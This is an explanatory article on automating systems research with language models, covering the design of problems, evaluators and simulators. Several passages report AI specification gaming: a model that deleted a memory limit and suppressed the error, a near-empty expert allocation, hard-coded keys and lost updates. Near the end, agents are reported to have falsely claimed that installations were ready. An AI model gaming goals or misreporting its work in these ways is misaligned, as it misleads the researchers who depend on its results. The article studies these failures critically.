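# How far AI systems can automate empirical computer-systems research

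## The stages of a systems research project and what it means to delegate them

Empirical computer-systems research is the branch of computer science that builds and measures the software other software runs on. It usually studies schedulers, caches, databases, networks and the software that serves AI models to users. A typical finding is that one way of placing jobs on machines costs less than the best known way, for particular jobs under particular conditions. Some papers contain proofs, but most rely mainly on measurements to support their claims.

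Since 2025, several groups have handed parts of this work to large language models. The case for doing so rests on how easily a computer can check the result. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UC Berkeley, argues that anyone can run the new algorithm and the old one on the same jobs and compare the numbers. This argument covers performance problems, which concern speed, cost and the use of hardware. By the paper's own brief count, an algorithm for such a problem is the core contribution of over a third of the papers at five leading venues. The argument applies less well to the rest of the field. Murat Demirbas (2025), a distributed-systems researcher, noted in a blog review of the paper that correctness is mostly trivial in its examples and that none of them involves concurrency, security or fault tolerance.

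### Five stages, on one example

Cloud providers sell spare machines, called spot instances, typically for 60% to 90% less than ordinary "on-demand" machines. The provider can take them back at any moment, and every move to a new machine takes set-up time. Someone with a long job and a deadline must therefore repeatedly choose whether to run on a spot machine, pay full price for an on-demand one, or wait. A scheduler is the program that makes this choice. Wu and colleagues published a prize-winning paper on this problem, *Can't Be Late*, in 2024. Cheng and colleagues gave the same problem to language models a year later, so the project has been done once by people and once with partial automation.

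A project like this takes weeks or months, and Cheng and colleagues divide it into five stages. The first is problem formulation, in which the researcher decides what to improve and what to hold fixed. The resulting problem statement may be no longer than a paragraph. For the spot scheduler, the problem is roughly to run one job on one machine in one cloud region as cheaply as possible while never missing the deadline. *How to Build a Research System in Your Spare Time*, a guide from 2010, says that even a researcher who already has a problem should confirm that it is real and important before building anything, or risk "solving a non-problem".

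The researcher then builds an evaluation framework for trying out solutions. This can be the real system, but testing a scheduler on a real cloud means renting machines and waiting for jobs to finish. Researchers often write a simulator instead, which is software that imitates a computer system closely enough to predict how a design would perform. Its fidelity is how closely its results match those of the real system. The simulator runs a workload, the stream of jobs, queries or requests on which researchers measure a system. A trace is a recorded workload. The traces for the spot scheduler matter mainly because they record when spot machines were available and for how long. A benchmark fixes a set of workloads, metrics and rules so that different groups can compare their systems. Researchers also need a baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat.

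In the solution stage, the researcher designs the method. Wu and colleagues designed a policy called Uniform Progress. Suppose a job needs 10 hours of computing and the deadline is 16 hours away. Steady progress means completing 10/16, or 0.625, hours of work per hour, so after 8 hours the job should have completed 5 hours of work. If it has completed only 4, it is behind schedule, and the scheduler uses a spot machine if one is available and an on-demand machine otherwise. If the job is on or ahead of schedule, the scheduler uses a spot machine if one is available and otherwise waits at no cost. To avoid needless switching, a job on an on-demand machine stays there until it is ahead of schedule by twice the set-up delay.

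In the next stage, evaluation, the researcher implements the policy, runs it on the traces and compares its cost with the baseline's. If the policy brings no improvement, the researcher returns to the solution stage, and may repeat this loop many times. In an automated project, each version of the algorithm is called a candidate, and a program called the evaluator runs each candidate and returns a score and other feedback. The evaluator for the spot scheduler varied the set-up delay, the cloud region, the type of hardware and the length of the job relative to its deadline. Any candidate that missed a deadline was invalid, however much money it saved.

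The write-up turns all this into a claim that other people can assess. That claim depends heavily on earlier choices, including the choice of baseline. The best policy from the language models saved on average 7% more than Uniform Progress, and 23.8% more than a simpler "greedy" policy that stays on spot machines until another interruption would endanger the deadline. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret either number.

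### Where the time goes

Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 31 PhD students in systems research about how they divide their effort. Algorithm design took 21.5% of it and evaluation 20.1%, leaving 58.4% for everything else.

These figures are rough because the students estimated their own time and all attended one US university. The sample excludes professors and industrial researchers, who may well spend more of the week choosing problems or revising drafts. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper that the Berkeley group released that December, moves the survey to an appendix and labels it a pilot. The survey is still useful for correcting looser claims. In a plain-language account for SIGOPS, the operating-systems section of the Association for Computing Machinery, the group wrote that researchers "typically spend most of their time" in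 the cycle of designing, implementing and evaluating. In the survey, algorithm design and evaluation took up well under half of the students' time.

### Executing a stage and deciding its aim

Delegating a stage means letting AI do it and using the result without a person redoing the work. A researcher who reads or tests an AI-written scheduler has still delegated the writing, unless they rewrite it from scratch.

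Delegating a stage can mean handing over its execution, which is the work of producing the simulator, the policy or the measurements. It can also mean handing over the decision about what the stage should aim at or what will count as success. A language model can write a spot scheduler without deciding whether missed deadlines are forbidden or only penalized, yet that choice affects which scheduler performs best. If one miss in a hundred were acceptable, a policy could wait longer for cheap machines. In the single-region version of the Berkeley experiment, the two kinds of work were divided as follows.

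| Stage | Who executed it | Who set its aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem formulation | Wu and colleagues, in 2024 | Wu and colleagues |
| Evaluation framework | Wu and colleagues wrote the simulator; the Berkeley team picked configurations and sampled traces | Both teams |
| Solution | Two language models, over 400 rounds | The Berkeley team, through the prompt and the starting program |
| Evaluation | An automatic evaluator | The Berkeley team: highest average saving, no missed deadlines |
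| Write-up | The Berkeley team | The Berkeley team |

The right-hand column lists only people. It also shows that the language models started with a problem worth solving, a working simulator and a strong baseline, all from an earlier human project.

Setting the aim can be hard even for people who know the system well. In another case study, on spreading the load of an AI model across several processors, Cheng and colleagues wanted both an even load and a fast balancing algorithm, and they struggled to decide how to weigh one against the other. Choosing a benchmark is also part of setting the aim. Marc Brooker, on Marc's Blog (2025), complained that TPC-C, a long-established benchmark for transaction databases, is "mostly meaningless" because it represents its target workloads so poorly, and that academic and commercial systems overfit to it anyway. An AI told to improve a TPC-C score would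 have the same incentive to overfit, and could do so much faster.

Much of the execution can now proceed without an expert present. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, an October 2026 case study from chip-design software, the researchers deliberately took up questions they did not know well and found that substantial algorithmic work could proceed with little continuous input from specialists. Some of the results became useful tools, but the researchers still had to compare the results with practical alternatives, and others failed that comparison.

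Work that looks like routine execution can involve a good deal of deciding. Much current work uses agents, language models that work in a loop with tools such as a code editor, a compiler and a test runner. *ARE-bench* (2026) scores agents stage by stage on tasks from researchers' real working sessions, which are not specific to systems research. Seven models averaged 71.28% on coding and 59.47% on design. That fits the idea that deciding is harder than executing, but running the experiments was also among the three hardest stages for every model. *ARE-bench* attributes the difficulty of both design and running to the judgement they require about whether an experiment can answer the question at all.

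Demirbas raises a related worry about the researchers themselves. Evaluation work is tedious, but he thinks the tedium often makes a researcher think about the point of the system or notice that the measurements are worthless. His example is a test that uses closed-loop clients, which wait for each reply before sending the next request. A slow system then receives fewer requests, so it looks healthier than it would under real traffic. Researchers who receive only a score may miss a flaw that they could have spotted by building and running the test by hand. This is a suspicion from experience, and Demirbas offers no measurements to support it. Cheng and colleagues report that they could readily understand the algorithms their language models produced, which is some reassurance about the solutions but not about the test set-up.

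A person who delegates execution still has more to do than make decisions, because delegation can create work of its own. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives an approximate time budget for a ten-day project on multiple-choice questions, in which agents produced all of the content. The researcher spent about 80 hours on the project, and 52.5% of that time went on building and operating the pipeline, work that existed only because of the delegation. Framing the problem took 10%, and designing the evaluation and analysing the results took 15%. This was one project, outside systems research, and the share for pipeline work might shrink on a second attempt with the same tools.

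### From tuning settings to writing code

Researchers applied machine learning to systems well before language models could write a scheduler. For about a decade, most of that work treated the system as a black box. A tuner adjusted its configuration settings from outside, or a trained model replaced one component, such as a database's query planner, and made predictions while the system ran. Chieh-Jan Mike Liang and colleagues point out in SIGOPS's *The Next Horizon of System Intelligence* that engineers first had to choose the settings, input features, objective and constraints. A language model that writes code works before deployment and produces ordinary source code, which engineers can read and debug, and which runs without a slow or unpredictable model inside it. Code allows a much wider range of solutions than a list of settings, but someone still has to supply the objective and the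 constraints.

The Berkeley group named the newer approach AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). In this approach, language models write candidate solutions in a loop and an evaluator scores them. In October 2025, the group claimed only that ADRS automated the solution and evaluation stages. Cheng and colleagues wrote that it made the researcher's work in the other three stages "neither harder nor easier". The December paper also limited the automation to those two stages and described the effect on the others as neutral.

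That was probably too generous about the evaluation framework. A slow test matters little when a person tries a handful of designs over several weeks, but it holds up a loop that produces hundreds of candidates. By April 2026, an overlapping team was calling the evaluation set-up the primary bottleneck (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Research for Databases*). Their example is PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. To test one new rule for what it keeps in memory, a researcher has to recompile the program (3 minutes), load a standard dataset (30 minutes) and run the queries (another 30). At over an hour per candidate, a search of several hundred candidates takes weeks. A faster test requires a simulator or some other shortcut, which people had been building by hand.

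So Cheng and colleagues also used language models to improve the evaluator alongside the candidates, which they call co-evolution. Other work in 2026 also applied agents to evaluation tools. *SIRIS* (2026) describes Simthesizer, by Kim and colleagues, in which a coding agent adds requested features to a simulator of AI-serving software, and each extension is checked by measuring its error in predicting throughput. *SIRIS* itself tests whether agents can tell when a simulator's limitations would change a design decision.

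With this step, AI also begins to make some of the decisions. In one of the database studies, the outer loop selects which queries to test candidates on, so it partly determines what counts as a good candidate. The researchers still chose the final measure, query latency on two standard benchmarks, and they worked only on performance problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

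## Choosing and stating the problem

Automated search suits only some problems, and *Barbarians at the Gate* gives three tests for recognising them. First, the improvement should be confined to a small, self-contained piece of code. Load balancers, which decide which server gets each request, easily meet this test, as do cache policies, which decide what to discard when fast memory fills up. Consensus protocols, which let several machines agree on one order of commands even when some crash, do not meet it because their logic runs through the message handling, stored state and failure detection on every machine. In their SIGOPS post, Cheng and colleagues named Paxos and Raft, two well-known consensus protocols, as still too hard for language models, which struggled to reason across many files.

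The second test is whether an evaluator can reliably determine which of two candidates performs better and whether both give the same answers. This is simple for a load balancer, where the evaluator can measure how evenly the work is spread and check that every request reaches a copy of the right service. It is much harder for a query plan, the series of steps by which a database answers a query. A rewritten plan is easy to time, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite returns the same rows as the original. A researcher could still pass the test by allowing only rewrites that are provably safe, such as changing the order in which the database combines tables.

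Third, each evaluation must be fast and cheap. The PostgreSQL test took 10 hours and cost $200 per candidate, so testing 500 candidates one after another would take about seven months and cost $100,000. Evaluating candidates with training runs across thousands of processors is therefore impractical. The Berkeley group adds that this approach offers little benefit for problems an existing mathematical solver can handle directly.

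The consensus example is already out of date. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, first gave a general-purpose coding agent an existing codebase and 20 rounds to improve on it. The agent's best protocol had a mean latency of 180 milliseconds, compared with 196 for the best existing one. Progress stalled after two rounds, and many later versions stopped serving clients even though most machines were still running.

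The researchers then built support for consensus: an organised collection of ideas from published protocols, a code skeleton that handled the routine infrastructure, and a library for machine-checked safety proofs. With these, an agent designed a new protocol in about 24 hours for about $199. Its mean latency was 12.2% lower than that of the fastest existing protocol when half the operations were writes and 33.3% lower when 5% were, but its 99th-percentile latency was 13.8% higher in the write-heavy case. The two trials were not a controlled comparison, because the first agent's codebase lacked two of the designs that the new protocol builds on. The result still suggests that the first test depends partly on preparation, since people who knew consensus well had to build the skeleton that let the agent concentrate on the protocol's logic.

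### What the one-third estimate covers

The Berkeley group counted papers at NSDI, OSDI, SOSP, SIGMOD and VLDB, which cover networking, systems and databases, and found that over a third had performance algorithms at their core. A paper in that third can still fail one of the tests, as a faster consensus protocol would have in 2025, so the figure is better read as a rough upper limit on what the 2025 method could address.

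The other papers make contributions that are hard to measure with a score, such as a new abstraction, a security guarantee or a new way to observe real systems. *Systems for Agents, Agents for Systems* describes a workshop on Internet measurement where participants agreed that agents could not yet invent new measurement tools or techniques. They expected agents to cut weeks of student work to days, but only on well-understood tasks with checkable results.

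A problem can pass all three tests and still not be worth solving. Brooker (2025), in *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, questions the third test. He thinks too much energy already goes into "number go up" research without enough attention to whether the number matters.

### Writing the problem down

Cheng and colleagues recommend a prompt that states the problem, the evaluation criteria (including any correctness constraints) and the context, such as the interfaces the code must use. The researcher also supplies a starting program and sometimes hints. Cheng's group suggests refining the draft prompt with a chatbot before the search begins. In their experience, a structured prompt was crucial for reducing invalid candidates and specification gaming, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap in the stated goal or its test.

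People tend to leave obvious constraints out of a problem statement. In the Berkeley study on spreading an AI model's load, the model had many sub-networks, called experts. One candidate solution achieved an excellent balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of them. The researchers then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

**Evaluation criteria.** When a problem has two goals, someone has to set an exchange rate between them. Another task was to reorder a table so that a language model reading it row by row could reuse more of its earlier computation. The score combined the reuse rate with the running time of the reordering program:

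score = w × reuse rate + (1 − w) × 1/(1 + running time)

The October paper set w at 0.5. The formula in the December paper uses 0.95, although the accompanying text still describes the two goals as equally weighted. Suppose a candidate cuts the running time from 3 seconds to 1, which raises the last term from 0.25 to 0.5. That gain would make up for losing 25 percentage points of reuse with w at 0.5, but only about 1.3 points with w at 0.95. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future tools could show researchers pairs of solutions and infer the weights from their choices, so researchers would still supply the preferences but would not have to calculate the weights.

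Giving a model more code as context does not always help. On a task about copying data cheaply between clouds, models that were shown the simulator's internals wasted rounds on irrelevant details. Giving them a single function to rewrite and a few helpers worked better. The researcher also has to specify which code the model may change. In a study on placing AI models on processors, a model that could rewrite the whole file deleted the memory limit, and its program then caught the resulting error and kept running.

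**Starting program.** For the spot scheduler, the search did better when it started from the simple greedy policy than from Uniform Progress, the stronger published method. The researchers think the stronger start restricted exploration. On the table-reordering problem, however, the search stagnated from a very basic program, while starting from the published method led to a version three times faster. In a follow-up experiment on that problem, searches that started from several copies of the published method never scored above 0.74, while starting from a set of structurally different programs led to a score of 0.7755. The group now recommends three to five varied starting programs. The evidence for a general rule is thin because the follow-up covers one problem and the students who ran the October studies used widely different settings.

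Hints can help or hurt an AI system's search for better designs. In transaction scheduling, which orders database operations to reduce conflicts, hints about grouping transactions into batches steered the search towards poor designs. Without them, it found a policy that was 30% faster. On the expert-balancing problem, however, the researchers thought hints could have avoided many wasted rounds. They now advise starting with no hints and adding a specific one when the score stops improving. Progress on expert balancing stalled after 12 rounds, and a hint about proportional allocation then raised the score by 28%. On the cloud-copying task, a hint to send data along a shared tree of routes improved a stalled search by 48%.

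Hints like these give the model much of the idea. Cheng and colleagues also present the expert-balancing solution as an example of a model borrowing from another field, because it used an 18th-century method for allotting seats in Congress. But in the run with the hint, a person had already pointed the model towards proportional allocation.

### Specification cards

A prompt for one scheduling function can leave a lot to the surrounding system. When an agent builds the entire system, the specification has to cover much more. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, describe Jitskit, a pipeline in which agents write a complete key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by key. It takes three cards as input:

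- The environment card lists the available resources. The published example has 64 virtual processors, fast solid-state storage and a memory budget of 8 GB.
- The workload card describes the traffic: 250 million keys, values of 100 bytes, half reads and half writes, and a few keys that receive most of the requests.
- The requirement card sets out what must always hold, such as that a read returns the last value written. It also includes the goal, which in these experiments was maximum throughput.

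Liu and colleagues advise making the first two cards as specific as possible, because each firm assumption lets the agent specialise more. The requirement card needs more care, because extra rules can exclude good designs and missing rules can let the agent game the task.

Even a numerical requirement can be incomplete. Given the 8 GB budget, the agent built an index that filled all of it, and the store ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. The person who wrote the card had assumed that any sensible design would leave some memory free. Once the researchers added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. Testing did not catch every omission. If a card gave only one value size, the finished store hard-coded it and silently cut or padded values of any other size. Liu and colleagues conclude that specification, rather than code generation, is now the bottleneck.

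Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, trace part of the trouble to the cards' format, which is ordinary language inside a structured file. When they used Jitskit, the agent exploited loose wording about consistency and produced a store that lost updates. They propose that the designer pick operations and a consistency guarantee from a menu, and that an agent then assemble a formal specification from reviewed parts. The proposed pipeline has open problems. For example, requirements that each make sense can be impossible to satisfy together, and the designer still has to pick the right guarantee.

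### An example: "make the cache faster"

Suppose a team keeps popular database records in memory and asks an agent to make this cache faster. The team might want to find more records in memory, lower the average response time, or avoid very slow responses. These goals can conflict. If a record in memory takes 1 millisecond to return and any other takes 20, a cache that holds the requested record 90% of the time averages 2.9 milliseconds. A new caching policy that raises this to 92% would lower the average to 2.52 milliseconds, but if it also adds half a millisecond to every request, the average becomes 3.02, which is slower than before.

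A usable specification might look like this, with invented values.

| Line | Example entry | Who can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Rewrite only the rule that chooses which record to discard | An agent can propose it after measuring where time goes |
| Goal | Lowest average response time | **Only a person** |
| Slow requests | 99th-percentile latency no higher than today | **Only a person** |
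| Freshness | Every read returns the last completed write | **Only a person** |
| Hardware | 16 processor cores, solid-state storage | An agent, by inspecting the machine |
| Memory budget | 8 GB | **Only a person** |
| Headroom | 15% of the budget left free | An agent, by testing under load |
| Workload | Two weeks of recorded requests, 95% of them reads | An agent can summarise the logs |
| Future changes | New kinds of key and record sizes up to 1 MB | **Only a person** |
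| Context | The cache's interface and current code | An agent |
| Starting programs | The current policy and three simple alternatives | An agent |
| Hints | None until the score stalls | Either |
| Search budget | $50 and one night | **Only a person** |

An agent could fill in every line with something plausible, but the lines marked for a person depend on what users will tolerate, what the company will pay for and what it plans to do next. The code and logs usually do not contain that information. For example, a different, faster design might be better if the service could accept records that were five seconds out of date, but testing the cache cannot determine whether users would mind.

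The line on future changes can determine whether a design is acceptable. In one Jitskit run on a recorded workload from Meta, the keys were closely packed whole numbers, so the agent used each key as an array index. This was fast but would fail with most other kinds of key, and Liu and colleagues treated it as gaming. They also note that if the deployment will always have such keys, the workload card should state this, and the same code then becomes a legitimate specialisation. Jitskit includes an auditing agent that looks for unstated assumptions and writes tests against them. AI can therefore help to find missing lines, but a person still has to decide which assumptions are intended.

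### Who chooses the problem

*Barbarians at the Gate*, from the Berkeley group, predicts that as the tools solve more problems on their own, researchers will spend more time choosing problems and formulating them precisely, much as an academic adviser does with students. Experience so far fits the prediction about formulating problems. With Jitskit, most of the human effort shifted from writing code to refining the specification and the evaluator. Burgelin and colleagues likewise argue that their agent needed experts in consensus before, during and after the search.

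Brooker agrees that choosing and formulating problems separates good systems research from weak. He doubts that academic researchers are ready to do more of it, because choosing problems already seems to be their bottleneck. He argues that many academics have lost touch with the problems that users of systems face, and that forming a vision of the future takes more experience and taste than optimising a number. If he is right, researchers who save time on coding will not automatically ask better questions.

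It is also uncertain how long choosing the problem will remain a human task. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), which covers science in general, argues that formal criteria cannot fully capture a question's importance, so experts still have to judge it. But language models can already propose problems similar to the ones people choose. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from AI agents with 2026 papers by human researchers in several fields, including machine-learning systems. The agents' ideas matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than they matched the papers' approaches and research plans.

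Part of that gap arises because approaches are more specific than problems, and even human papers match one another less often on them. After allowing for this, one of the two models still did better on problems than on approaches, while the other reached about a third of the human level on both. These results give little reason to think that choosing a problem is the hardest part of research for AI. People also still influence the choice when they delegate it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent pick its own question, and changes to the one or two sentences setting the research area coincided with large shifts in what it proposed.

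A match with published papers shows only that an agent's problem resembles what the field already studies. If Brooker is right that the field spends too much effort on numbers that don't matter, an agent could choose problems very similar to published ones and still choose badly.

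## Building the simulator and the test environment

A language model can write hundreds of candidates in minutes, so the length of a search depends mostly on how long each test takes. The PostgreSQL test from Cheng and colleagues takes 63 minutes per candidate, 30 of them spent loading data. Searching 300 candidates takes 315 hours, or 13 continuous days, and searching 500 takes 22 days. Testing five designs written by a person would take just over five hours.

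Some of the waiting is avoidable. *Barbarians at the Gate* recommends test machines that can save their state and return to it quickly, for example by cloning a database that already holds the data. Even if this removed the whole loading step, each test would still take 33 minutes, and 300 candidates would take about a week. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but not the computing bill.

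Most automated projects therefore test candidates in a simulator, though a detailed simulator can be slower than the real system. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of congestion control, the rules that decide how fast computers send data into a busy network. Simulating five seconds of traffic packet by packet in a 6,144-machine data centre takes between 11 and 27 hours. By contrast, a computer can check a new method for multiplying small matrices in less than a millisecond. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that popularised this kind of search, found one of its best-known results on that problem.

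### Speed against fidelity

Simulators gain speed by leaving out details, and the skill lies in choosing which ones. In the Berkeley study on transaction scheduling, the simulator treated every database operation as taking one unit of time. This ignores the large difference between reading from memory and reading from disk, but it still captures which orderings make transactions wait for one another, which is what the study was investigating. With this simulator, 100 rounds of search took under two hours and cost less than $20.

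*Barbarians at the Gate* recommends building a simulator for one problem at a time and modelling only the behaviour that matters to that problem. For example, a simulator for processor scheduling can omit most of the operating system. The right level of detail also depends on what the candidate policies might do. If every existing policy ignores some piece of information, a simulator without it will predict their performance well, but it will also prevent the search from finding a policy that uses it.

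Cheng and colleagues list three other ways to reduce the resources a test needs: predict overall performance from a simpler measure, run fewer queries, or allow a narrower range of candidates. The simpler measure may not track real performance, the remaining queries may be unrepresentative, and the excluded candidates may include the best one.

Even with a sound simulator, random variation makes accurate measurements slow. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) describes an evaluator that estimates error rates by running many random trials. Halving the statistical error of such an estimate generally requires four times as many trials. Each of the paper's two search tasks took about four days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs) and cost about $2,500 in language-model fees.

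### Cascades

A researcher can combine tests from several points on this scale in a cascade, where every candidate goes through a fast, rough test and only the best continue to slower, more faithful ones. *Barbarians at the Gate* suggests starting with a simple cost formula, then using simulators of increasing detail, then an emulator, and finally the real system. People already work this way when they prototype quickly and measure carefully later.

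The savings can be large. Here is how a cascade might work for the PostgreSQL problem, with invented figures for the first two tests.

| Test | Candidates | Time for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost formula | 500 | 1 second | 8 minutes |
| Simulator | 50 | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| Real PostgreSQL | 5 | 63 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes |

The whole search takes a little over six hours instead of 22 days, and the five real tests still take up most of that time.

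The quick test at the start is the weak point. If the cost formula ranks the best candidate 60th, that candidate never reaches the simulator, and no later test reveals the loss. In the Berkeley group's study of database indexes, the database's own cost estimates favoured a method that made queries slower. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites research showing that unreliable quick tests can even increase the total resources a search uses, because the slower, more demanding tests are run on the wrong candidates.

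A long search makes this worse because it gradually moves towards candidates that score too highly on the quick test. Liu and colleagues show this with data on a fluorescent protein. They trained a model on variants close to the natural protein to predict brightness, then used its predictions to guide a search. As the search moved further from the natural protein, predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

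### Improving the simulator during the search

One response is to keep correcting the quick test with results from the real system. Cheng and colleagues had language models do this in their work on co-evolution. Their simulator study concerns PostgreSQL's buffer cache, which holds pages (fixed-size blocks of data) in memory. The cache's eviction policy chooses which page to drop when the cache is full.

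PostgreSQL's default policy, Clock, gives each page a usage count. It cycles through the pages, lowering each count by one, until it finds a page whose count is zero, and drops that page. This tends to keep recently used pages, which is a poor choice when a query reads a whole table, because the query rarely needs a page again after reading it. A stronger published policy, PBM-Sampling, tracks the progress of every running scan. It picks some pages at random, estimates when a scan will next reach each one, and drops the page with the longest wait.

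The team began by asking Cursor, an AI coding tool, to write a simulator from PostgreSQL's buffer-cache code, with Clock as the only example policy. They assumed that a close structural copy would make new policies easy to move back into PostgreSQL. The simulator included the usage counts and lookup tables but not the progress of running scans, which PostgreSQL keeps in another component. Because no candidate policy could use scan progress, the search could not find anything like PBM-Sampling and converged on weaker policies.

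The researchers then added an outer loop, which works as follows:

1. A language model edits the simulator, with the full PostgreSQL implementation as context, to produce new variants.
2. An inner loop spends 50 rounds searching for good eviction policies in the simulated environment.
3. The framework builds the best policies into real PostgreSQL, checks them with unit tests and measures their performance.
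4. It ranks the simulator variants by how well their best policies performed on the real database, and uses the measurements to guide the next edits.

The loop ran for five generations. Testing 250 candidates directly on PostgreSQL would take about 11 days at 63 minutes each, while testing only one policy per generation there would take a little over five hours. Under the ranking rule, a simulator can do well even if its predictions are somewhat inaccurate, provided that it leads the search to policies that work.

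The early revisions, by contrast, gave policies too much freedom. A candidate could inspect the entire buffer cache before choosing a page, which is unrealistic in the real database. To correct this, the outer loop used three known policies: Clock, PBM-Sampling and the related PBM-PQ. Their code and measured performance showed what was feasible inside PostgreSQL. The language model also added scan progress to the simulator because the two PBM policies depend on it.

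Measurements from the real database also exposed a problem with how the simulator scored policies. It had used hit rate, the share of requests that find their page already in memory. But dropping a page that a query has modified is slow, because the database must first write the changes to disk. The final simulator counted 100 microseconds for a random read and 200 for writing out a modified page.

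Suppose one policy has 100 misses and drops a modified page in 50 of them. Its total delay is 100 × 100 + 50 × 200, or 20,000 microseconds. Another policy has 120 misses but drops only 10 modified pages, so its total delay is 14,000 microseconds. The second policy has a lower hit rate but spends less time waiting for the disk. Once the score included these delays, the search began to favour policies that dropped unmodified pages first.

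The search started from PBM-Sampling, and the best policy it found is a refinement of that program. This policy first looks for an unused slot, considers more pages before choosing, and prefers pages that are unmodified and have not been used recently. On real PostgreSQL, its hit rate was up to 19.8% higher than the best baseline's, and it read and wrote 11.4% less data.

These are real measurements, averaged over three runs, so they do not depend on the simulator's accuracy. But the 19.8% is the largest gain across several levels of parallel load, and all the results come from TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries. The search used some of the same queries. The paper reports hit rate and disk traffic for this study but not query time, even though the simulator's revision showed that hit rate can be misleading.

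It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from improving the simulator, because Cheng and colleagues describe how the first version failed but do not compare the final result with a search that used one carefully written, fixed simulator. The method also relied heavily on earlier human work, since the missing information was scan progress and the outer loop had two published policies that used it. On a problem where nobody has yet discovered which information matters, there would be less to calibrate against.

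Janus provides a better-controlled test of a similar idea. Liu and colleagues compared it with a search that had the same budget of resource-intensive tests but no evolving evaluators. In Janus, these evaluators are short programs, written by a language model, that predict how a candidate will perform. The system adjusts them as results arrive and gives more weight to those whose recommendations turn out well. It uses them only to decide which candidates to test next. No candidate can become the current best, or the basis for further candidates, until it has gone through the resource-intensive test. Janus sends some candidates to that test without a prediction, in case all the evaluators are wrong about them.

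Janus needed 59.1% fewer resource-intensive tests on average to reach 99% of the other search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 16.7% to 82.8% across five tasks, with three runs of each. On the only computer-systems task, managing the queue in a network router, Janus needed 100 tests instead of 222. Its final solution was 6.0% better than the starting program, compared with 5.2% when the researchers stopped the predictors from evolving, so most of the benefit came from needing fewer tests. The resource-intensive test on this task was itself a network simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the solution would work on physical equipment.

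### Adding features to a simulator

A simulator can also fall behind the system it imitates. This happens quickly with software that serves language models, because new techniques arrive faster than people can add them to simulators. *Simthesizer* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to add them instead.

The user describes a feature in ordinary language, and the agent turns this into a specification that covers everything likely to affect timing. If the reference material leaves an important choice open, the agent is supposed to ask the user instead of picking a default. It then works out which part of the simulator should handle each item before writing code. The procedure also checks for undeclared approximations, unexplained constants and departures from the plan.

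Code can pass all of these checks and still model the wrong system, so the agent also compares the simulator with outside evidence. When the real system is available, the agent runs the same workload on both and compares details such as queue lengths and the make-up of each batch. For hardware that is not yet on sale, it relies on published results and existing implementations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this second kind of check does not establish that the simulator matches the real system.

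The worked example is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens (pieces of text) and a large model checks them all at once. If the small model drafts three tokens, the large one has to process four positions, because it also produces a token of its own. The agent's first version counted the extra position only in the large model's final layer, so in this example it would leave out a quarter of the work in all the earlier layers.

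The simulator therefore overestimated throughput by 13.4%. This first version would not have looked wrong on its own, but comparison with the real system revealed the gap, and the agent traced it to the miscounted positions. After another revision, the simulator underestimated total throughput by 4.7%.

To test how much the underlying simulator mattered, the researchers had the same agent add three features to their own simulator and to two existing ones, LLMServingSim2.0 and Vidur. The agent had the same procedure, reference material and performance data each time, and no human help. Average throughput error was 2.51% on their own simulator and 6.03% on the existing ones.

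Since the agent was the same, the difference of about 3.5 percentage points comes from the simulator, which people designed. It represents a serving system as a graph of small steps: computations, data transfers, and decisions such as which requests to process together. An agent can often add a feature by connecting a few new steps. In the older simulators, many of those decisions sit inside a fixed loop, so one feature can require changes in several places. The advantage appeared in the two features that needed these coordinated changes. For the simplest feature, which stores part of the model's working memory in a compressed form, all three simulators had low errors.

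People also designed the agent's working procedure, which cut the throughput error on speculative decoding from 4.70% to 2.84%. Without it, the agent often started coding from an incomplete specification. The two comparisons cover different sets of features, so their gains cannot be added together. Neither includes extensions written by people, so the study shows that an agent can do this work fairly accurately, but not whether it does it better than an expert.

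The new simulator was also faster, by an average of about 165 times compared with LLMServingSim2.0 and 6.7 times compared with Vidur.

Throughput, however, is one of the easier quantities to get right. When the new simulator was tested before the agent added anything, throughput errors stayed below 5%, but the average time to the first token was off by 17% to 22% in three of four cases. An error that large might not affect a study of total capacity, but it could easily distort the results of a study of response times. *SIRIS* examines the separate task of judging whether an error matters for a particular decision.

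### Getting published code to run

Researchers usually need someone else's simulator, or the code for a baseline, as part of their test environment, and getting it to run can take days. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get the code for 44 machine-learning projects running, all created in 2024 or later.

Each agent started with a clean software environment on a machine with two GPUs. The GPU drivers were already installed, but the agent had to install the machine-learning libraries and build tools. It could add helper files but not change the project's existing code. After the agent finished, hidden tests checked several ways of running the project.

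| Hidden test | Success rate across four agents |
| --- | --- |
| The program runs on an ordinary processor | 51.7–58.6% |
| The installed software can detect a GPU | 79.5–93.2% |
| The program runs on one GPU | 41.9–48.8% |
| The program runs on several GPUs | 34.4–37.5% |

The rates are not perfectly comparable because some projects do not support every way of running, but the drop between detecting a GPU and using one is too large for that to explain. Many projects depend on small pieces of compiled code that must match the exact versions of the other software. In one case, two agents both failed because they installed a library that seemed to load normally but lacked the compiled part the project needed. Each spent more than ten minutes and installed over 11 GB of software.

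The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether the installation had worked. Three of them made 14 to 20 false claims each that some capability was ready, often because the installation had finished without errors. The fourth, based on OpenAI's Codex, was no better at getting the programs to run but made only 4 false claims, partly because it tended to leave a field blank when it was unsure.

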